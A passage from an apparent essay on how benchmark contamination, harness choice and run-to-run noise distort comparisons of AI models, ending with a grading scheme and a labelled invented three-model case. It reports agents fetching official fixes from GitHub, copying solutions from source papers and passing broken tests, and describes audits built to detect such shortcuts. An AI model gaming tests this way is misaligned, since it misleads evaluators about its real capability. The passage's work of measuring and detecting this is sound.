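With so few tasks, the standard error of each lead is about nine points, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be chance. The 38-point change between OpenHands and PI is too large to attribute easily to chance (*z* ≈ 3.1). Part of the reason for the change is that PI sets no default time limit on commands, and some runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits. It may have learned to do this in a similar harness during training, but an outsider can't check.

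Other studies found that the harness had smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, no more than rerunning the same harness did. The harness mattered more for particular models. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

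DeepSeek had tested for this problem itself. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), warns that a model can overfit to one harness but concludes that this model transfers well between harnesses. Liu and Han's results on their larger set of 445 tasks support that conclusion. They rule out differences of more than 3.2 points between any two of the harnesses tested with this model. The 14-point lead came from the 45 hardest tasks.

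Across many benchmarks, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the spread between models is 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in three harness settings. The harness is therefore most likely to change a ranking when two models have similar scores, or when one of them has a specific problem with the tools.

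Chance alone can also change the order of close models. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between two of them has a margin of error of about four points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same study found that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36.

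Repeating runs doesn't make up for a small set of tasks, because a different selection might have favoured the other model. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison using 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a five-point difference 80% of the time.

### Answers found on the web during the test

An agent with web access can find the benchmark while taking the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) checked whether three search agents made by Perplexity had retrieved copies of the test questions from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

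On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert questions, this happened for about 3.4% of questions with each agent. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 2% to 4% on GPQA. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points. That lowers the overall HLE score by only about 0.5 points (0.034 × 15), which matters only when two agents' scores are very close.

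The effect also differed between companies. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's previews. If they were compared with Perplexity's agents, only Perplexity's would have benefited from these pages. But the check covered only one site, and the other agents could have found the answers elsewhere.

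*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined all the pages that agents visited while answering medical questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams. The paper estimates that coming across benchmark pages inflated scores by up to 4%. This estimate is shaky because it compares questions where the agent came across such pages with questions where it didn't, and assumes both groups are equally hard. The largest effect was on a subset of HLE with only 149 questions.

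The answer to a coding task is often in the project's public history. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the official fix from GitHub. The team discarded those runs and cut off the network. In a planning test, an agent with web access and a terminal could also download a conventional planner, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether to allow that.

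### Faulty tests reward exposure

A faulty test can reject a correct solution, and knowing the official solution may then be the only reliable way to pass. OpenAI found many such tests in the audit of SWE-bench Verified that also included its recall probes. It selected 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

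- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task didn't specify. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution with another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics function, but the tests also check the repair of two others.
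- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% it found faulty amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass these without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer with no exposure would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. As scores approach 84%, further gains depend increasingly on the faulty problems, where exposure helps most.

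GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark. That share is slightly larger than the rise in the best score over the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so exposure could matter when comparing models. It probably doesn't account for all 31 successes, because some may have come from good guesses about a project's conventions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 to be.

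These figures imply that models pass many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but by the engineers' count the benchmark has only 482 sound ones. Even if the best model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, but the engineers gave this as the main fault for only about 69 tasks. So at least 36 of the passes must have been on tasks with other faults, such as hidden requirements. The model may have remembered the solutions or guessed the requirements, or the engineers may have been too quick to call a task broken. Much of the eight-month rise probably reflects better models, but we can't separate these causes using the total score.

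*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can apply the obvious remedy of comparing models on the sound tasks only. Ganhotra also notes that companies report scores despite known problems. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 has a note about evidence of memorisation next to the SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic's page for Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar footnote.

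### Auditing how an agent succeeded

Two proposals from 2026 examine how an agent reached a correct answer. The first, AcquaBench, includes the experiment in which Luo and Peng gave two Qwen models the answers. The benchmark runs each question under three conditions. CLEAN provides only the intended sources, GOLD adds a source with the correct answer, and SHAM adds a matching source with a wrong answer. A model that benefits from any extra source should score higher under both GOLD and SHAM than under CLEAN, while a model that copies the answer it is given should score higher only under GOLD.

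On 135 questions, the three open models scored 19 to 26 points higher with GOLD than with SHAM. That gap overstates the inflation, because SHAM's wrong answers also lowered scores to 7 to 8 points below CLEAN. The gain from CLEAN to GOLD, 11 to 18 points, is the better estimate.

The design gives good evidence of cause and effect, since only the supplied answer changes between GOLD and SHAM. A simple detector that looks for a single source containing both the question and the agent's answer worked well until Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources. The detector then failed, even though the models still benefited. The models were small, however, and the questions came from one collection. An evaluator could use the method on a closed model if they control what its search tool returns, but not if the company runs the search tool.

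HackDetect, the other proposal, uses a language model to examine records of finished runs (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*). The model looks for a shortcut that the test left open, evidence that the agent used it, and credit from the grader for the result. This standard is sensible because an agent may open a forbidden file without using it.

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. It found misleading successes in 67% of the records from Frontier Science, a set of research questions, mostly because agents had found the source paper and copied its solution. The rate was similar on AutoLab but at most 22% elsewhere, and five sets of records had no cases. For some benchmarks, the team had picked out suspicious records beforehand, so those rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

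In a check on 53 hand-labelled records, HackDetect caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions. Its precision was 0.94, largely because most of these records involved copying. If only 5% did, the same error rates would make about four in five flags wrong. The false-alarm rate must be lower on some benchmarks, since HackDetect flagged none of 300 records from one of them, but an evaluator would need to measure it for each benchmark.

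In the Frontier Science records, GPT-5.5 passed 283 of 480 runs and Kimi K2.6 passed 211, a lead of 15 percentage points. If we count only the passes that HackDetect classified as clean, the totals fall to about 93 and 54, and the lead falls to 8 points. These aren't corrected scores, because either model might have passed some of the excluded runs without the source paper.

Shao and colleagues found that shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, in five selected cases where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut. These cases show how large the inflation can be, but not its typical size.

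Neither audit detects whether a model was trained on tasks like those in the benchmark. In AcquaBench, anything a model learned in training already counts towards its CLEAN score. HackDetect did not flag any of three records in which the agent had apparently answered from memory. A closed model could therefore pass both audits even if much of its score came from training on similar tasks.

### Comparisons that hold up best

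A large lead is harder to attribute to exposure than a small one, especially if it persists when the tasks change. One example is Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5 in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. By the break-even formula, even if GPT-5 had gained nothing from exposure, exposure would have had to turn 26% of Gemini's would-be failures into successes to explain the lead with the original names, and 38% with scrambled names. Gemini was also ahead or level in all eight domains with the original names, and ahead in all eight with scrambled ones. By comparison, 2% would have been enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-R1 with the original names.

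Gemini 3.1 Pro was therefore very probably better than GPT-5 at tasks from these eight domains. It's less certain that Gemini was better at planning in general, since Google could have trained it more heavily on all eight domains than OpenAI trained GPT-5.

For agentic tests, the lead should also persist across harnesses. On the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks used by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 43 to 54 points in each of the four harnesses that ran both models. It also led in all four on the study's two other benchmarks, although by as little as three points. The large lead on Terminal-Bench 4 therefore doesn't depend on one harness, but the order of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra might.

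A comparison is also fairly safe when exposure to the tasks would have helped the system that lost. Conventional planners don't learn from web text, so if one beats a language model, exposure can't explain the win. In the Rovers domain, the planner Scorpion Maidu solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either set of names. If Gemini was trained on Rovers tasks, that training probably narrowed the gap.

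## Designing the evaluation and reporting what remains uncertain

An evaluator who designs a new test can avoid some of the problems with published scores. Each choice that reduces the influence of exposure takes more time, takes more money or makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Choosing the tasks

The easiest protection is to generate new instances just before the test. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025), in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, recommend this for public planning domains because solutions to the published instances are online. They count more than 60 PDDL domains with generators. Running a generator takes little time, but the evaluator should discard duplicates that differ only in object names, as with the controls for the recall probe.

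The number of objects can be misleading about difficulty. Katz and colleagues give the example of a Blocksworld test with 7 to 20 blocks where no plan is longer than 10 steps. Moving a block takes two steps, so no plan moves more than five blocks, and the solutions look much like those for small tasks. An evaluator should therefore report plan lengths too.

New instances rule out only memorised plans. Katz and colleagues would ideally use new domains as well, which protects better against exposure but takes much more work. Someone has to write the rules and a generator, check that the tasks are solvable, and match their difficulty to that of a familiar domain. The evaluator shouldn't draft the domain with a closed model's help, because that would send the domain to the model's provider before the test.

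A private domain also makes the test harder to reproduce. Other researchers can't rerun it or look for faulty tasks, which were common in SWE-bench Verified. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can first publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters them. A second team can hold a copy and repeat the test with other instances. After the last test, the evaluator can publish everything, with a canary string in each file. Even then, the company may have withdrawn the model, which would make an exact repeat impossible.

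The evaluator can then make matched versions of the tasks. The most useful set has a familiar domain and a new one, each with ordinary and scrambled names. Comparing these versions helps to separate the difficulty added by scrambling itself from the effect of losing familiar wording. This design takes four times as many model calls as a single version, and more if the evaluator tries several sets of names.

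Katz and colleagues doubt that renamed "mystery" domains are suitable for evaluating language models, since strange or misleading names can confuse a model. This is a good reason not to use the scrambled score as the main result. The objection applies less to a comparison of the score drops in two domains, because the names are about equally strange in both.

### Baselines, sample size and retirement

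A conventional planner should attempt every task, which usually takes little compute. Any plan it finds proves that the task is solvable and gives a rough measure of its difficulty. Katz and colleagues point out that naming a planner such as Fast Downward isn't enough, because some of its configurations look for an optimal plan and others for any valid plan. In Blocksworld, finding an optimal plan is NP-complete, but a simple method quickly finds a valid one. If the language model may give any valid plan, the planner should be configured to look for any valid plan too. The evaluator should also report the planner's time and memory limits, the number of model calls and any tools the models could use.

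The number of tasks depends on the smallest difference the evaluator needs to detect. Suppose that two models get different results on a share *D* of the tasks, and that their scores differ by *d*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a paired test needs about

*n* ≈ 7.8 *D* / *d*²

tasks. With *D* = 0.25, that is about 200 tasks for a 10-point difference and 780 for a five-point difference. The same formula applies to one model on two versions of the tasks. Comparing the drop in one domain with the drop in another takes twice as many tasks in each domain, so about 390 for a 10-point difference.

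Making the result more general requires testing more domains, rather than adding tasks from one domain. Katz and colleagues recommend testing many domains, and they note that later planning competitions used similar numbers of instances per domain so that no single domain dominated the total. For an evaluator who writes private domains by hand, covering many domains is likely to take the most work.

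Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for retiring tasks. A planning prompt normally contains the rules of the domain, so sending a single task to a provider reveals the whole domain. Unless a contract prevents the provider from training on the prompts, the evaluator should treat that provider's later models as possibly exposed to the domain, even if the next test uses new instances. The evaluator should therefore test all the models in a comparison within a short period. Next year's models will need a new domain, and their scores won't be directly comparable with this year's unless an older model is still available to test on both domains.

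### What only a developer can supply

Some evidence has to come from the company that trained the model. It could search its training data for Logistics tasks and report how many it found, without publishing the data. Companies often don't disclose even basic information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI doesn't disclose the five largest public datasets it used. A company could also let the evaluator test checkpoints from different stages of training. If the Logistics score jumped during one stage while the score in a private domain barely moved, training on similar tasks during that stage would be a likely cause.

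A third option is to plant test items in the training data on purpose. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose this as a way to estimate how much contamination raised a score and then correct for it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before training, the developer randomly chooses some test items, adds each to the training data a known number of times and keeps other items out.
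2. After training, the developer gives the planted and held-out items a membership score, such as Min-K%++, and fits a curve that converts the score into a probability of contamination.
3. The developer uses this curve to estimate the probability *c*<sub>*i*</sub> that each remaining item *i* was in the training data by accident.
4. With the help of another language model, the developer estimates the probability *q*<sub>*i*</sub> that the tested model would have answered the item correctly without contamination.

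If *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score for *n* items is

(1/*n*) Σ [*c*<sub>*i*</sub>*q*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>)*y*<sub>*i*</sub>].

For example, if a model correctly answers an item with *c*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0.9 and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0.4, the item counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1. A simpler version skips step 4 and gives less weight to items that were probably in the training data.

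Wei and colleagues tested the method on Hubble, a set of open models trained in pairs. Both models in a pair had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same 500 billion tokens of text, but one was also trained on benchmark items, with 1 to 256 copies of each. The clean model's score was the correct value for the method to recover. In the simulations, 30% of the 500 items in each test set were contaminated. The table shows the typical error in percentage points on MMLU.

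| Contaminated items | No correction | Less weight for suspect items | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction worked well when the contaminated items were selected at random and had many copies. It did harm when the items were easy, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. When the items were hard, it removed only about half of the error. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it still left an error of 9.1 points, down from 24.0.

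The simpler version needs only about ten planted items, while estimating *q*<sub>*i*</sub> takes several hundred. The planted texts don't have to come from the benchmark. A curve fitted to planted Wikipedia passages, using a related membership score, reduced the error for heavily copied MMLU items from 13.1 to 5.5 points. A developer might therefore correct a planning score without receiving the evaluator's private tasks, although nobody has tested whether the curve works for PDDL.

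The method's main limitation for planning is that it corrects only for contamination by exact copies of test items. Wei and colleagues treat any benefit to other items as generalisation that needs no correction. If a model had been trained on a million generated Logistics tasks, none of them in the test, the method would leave its score almost unchanged.

### Whether outside evaluators may inspect training data

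Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been giving outside evaluators access to internal information, and some may see training data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The company cites training information as an example of what it can't publish, and offers evaluators "deep access" instead. That access could include searching the training data, but the company doesn't promise this.

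OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which include access to training data where an assessment needs it. Apollo Research gets "relevant training data". METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and records of the model's attempts at tasks during it. Those records could show whether the run included Blocksworld or Logistics tasks.

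However, the four assessments cover alignment and safeguards and don't check for benchmark overlap. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of selected alignment tests and transcripts, with OpenAI deciding on any requests for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic says the assessors' access has "very narrow scopes". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

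The research organisation GovAI also did not include benchmark overlap among the three priorities it recommended in September. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists monitoring internal agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment.

An evaluator who inspected the training data might not be able to publish the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. A similar arrangement would still be useful for benchmarks. If METR stated that it had searched the training data and found Logistics tasks, that would be stronger evidence than any outside test, even if METR could not publish the examples.

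### A verdict in four grades

In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain in their reports how they checked for contamination, including close variants of the tasks in the training data and answers found by browsing. Four grades are enough to summarise the result of the training-data check.

| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Exposure shown | The developer confirms it, a search of the training data finds the tasks, or the model recalls public items far more often than matched new ones |
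| Exposure likely, effect unknown | The material has been public so long and so widely that exposure is probable, or the score drops unusually far when the wording changes, but there is no direct proof |
| No trace found | A test with matched controls and a known false-alarm rate finds nothing, and the report gives the smallest share of exposed items that it could reliably detect |
| Not assessable | No suitable test will run on the model, or the test could miss exposure to the entire benchmark |

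Each model needs two grades, one for exposure to the published instances and one for training on tasks in the same domain, because the evidence for the two can differ. If one test shows exposure and another doesn't detect it, the grade is still "exposure shown". No grade justifies subtracting points from a model's score.

### An invented comparison of three models

This case and its figures are invented. An evaluator wants to know which of three closed models, A, B and C, is best at planning deliveries under unfamiliar rules. She writes a domain modelled on Logistics, in which vans carry parcels within towns and barges carry them between towns. Each depot has room for only a few parcels, so a van may have to clear space before a barge can unload.

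Her exposure list shows that Logistics has been public since 2000 and PlanBench's 285 Logistics instances since 2023 at the latest, both well before the models' training cutoffs. The generator is public too. None of the three companies says whether it used Logistics in reinforcement learning. She has kept the barge domain only on her own computer.

For the recall probe, she removes the goals from 50 published Logistics instances and 50 new ones. Model A reproduces eight of the published goals and none of the new ones. If both sets were equally easy to guess, all eight reproduced goals would come from the published set only about 0.3% of the time. Model B reproduces none from either set, and model C returns a refusal to every prompt.

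Only B's provider returns probabilities for text that the user supplies. The evaluator uses these probabilities to compare all 285 published instances with 6,000 new ones and finds no difference. By the power rule, she could reliably detect exposure only if it covered at least 30% of the published instances with a detector efficacy of 0.5, or at least 50% with an efficacy of 0.3. With an efficacy of 0.1, she could easily miss exposure even if B had been exposed to all 285.

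She then runs the main test on 400 new Logistics tasks and 400 barge tasks, matched by plan length, and on scrambled copies of both. That takes 4,800 calls for the three models. The planner LAMA, set to look for any valid plan, solves every task. The table shows the percentage each model solves.

| Model | Logistics, usual names | Logistics, scrambled | Barges, usual names | Barges, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
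| A | 84 | 66 | 70 | 64 |
| B | 78 | 74 | 73 | 69 |
| C | 71 | 65 | 55 | 50 |

Scrambling the names lowers A's score by 18 points in Logistics and by 6 in the barge domain. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 7, so A probably benefited from familiar wording. The corresponding differences are 0 for B and 1 for C. B and C may still have benefited from practice that helps just as much when the names are scrambled.

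A leads B by six points in Logistics with the usual names, just outside the margin of error of about five. But the benefit lost when the wording is unfamiliar is large enough to explain this lead. In the barge domain, B is three points ahead of A, within the margin, and C trails both by at least 15 points. To explain A's lead over C, practice on similar domains would have had to let A solve a third of the problems it would otherwise have failed, assuming C gained nothing from such practice.

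For the published instances, the evaluator grades A "exposure shown", B "no trace found" and C "not assessable". For practice in the Logistics domain, the grades are "exposure shown" for A, because the published instances belong to that domain, and "exposure likely, effect unknown" for B and C. The evaluator will no longer use the barge domain to test later models from any of the three companies.

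### The limitation paragraph

Her paper should include a paragraph like this:

> All three models probably trained on Logistics tasks, which have been public since 2000. Model A reproduced the goals of 8 of 50 published instances and none of 50 matched new ones, so its training data very probably included some of the published instances. We found no trace of them in model B, but assuming a detector efficacy of 0.3, our test could reliably detect exposure only if B had trained on at least half of them. At an efficacy of 0.1, it could have missed exposure to all of them. We could not test model C for exposure to the published instances. Scrambling the names lowered A's score by 12 points more in Logistics than in our unpublished barge domain (95% interval 5 to 19), so exposure may explain A's lead over B in Logistics. We therefore base our ranking on the barge domain, where A and B are too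 close to rank and both lead C by at least 15 points. That domain resembles Logistics, and training on similar tasks may have raised any of the scores by an unknown amount. Our results do not support claims about planning outside delivery tasks.

If she had written only that contamination cannot be excluded, which is true of almost any closed model on a public benchmark, readers would have had no reason to trust one result more than another. They wouldn't know that A's lead over B is doubtful while the lead of both over C is much more certain, or that the check on B could have missed exposure to a third of the published instances. The abstract should also give the barge scores first, because a reader who sees only A's 84% in Logistics will probably take A for the best planner.
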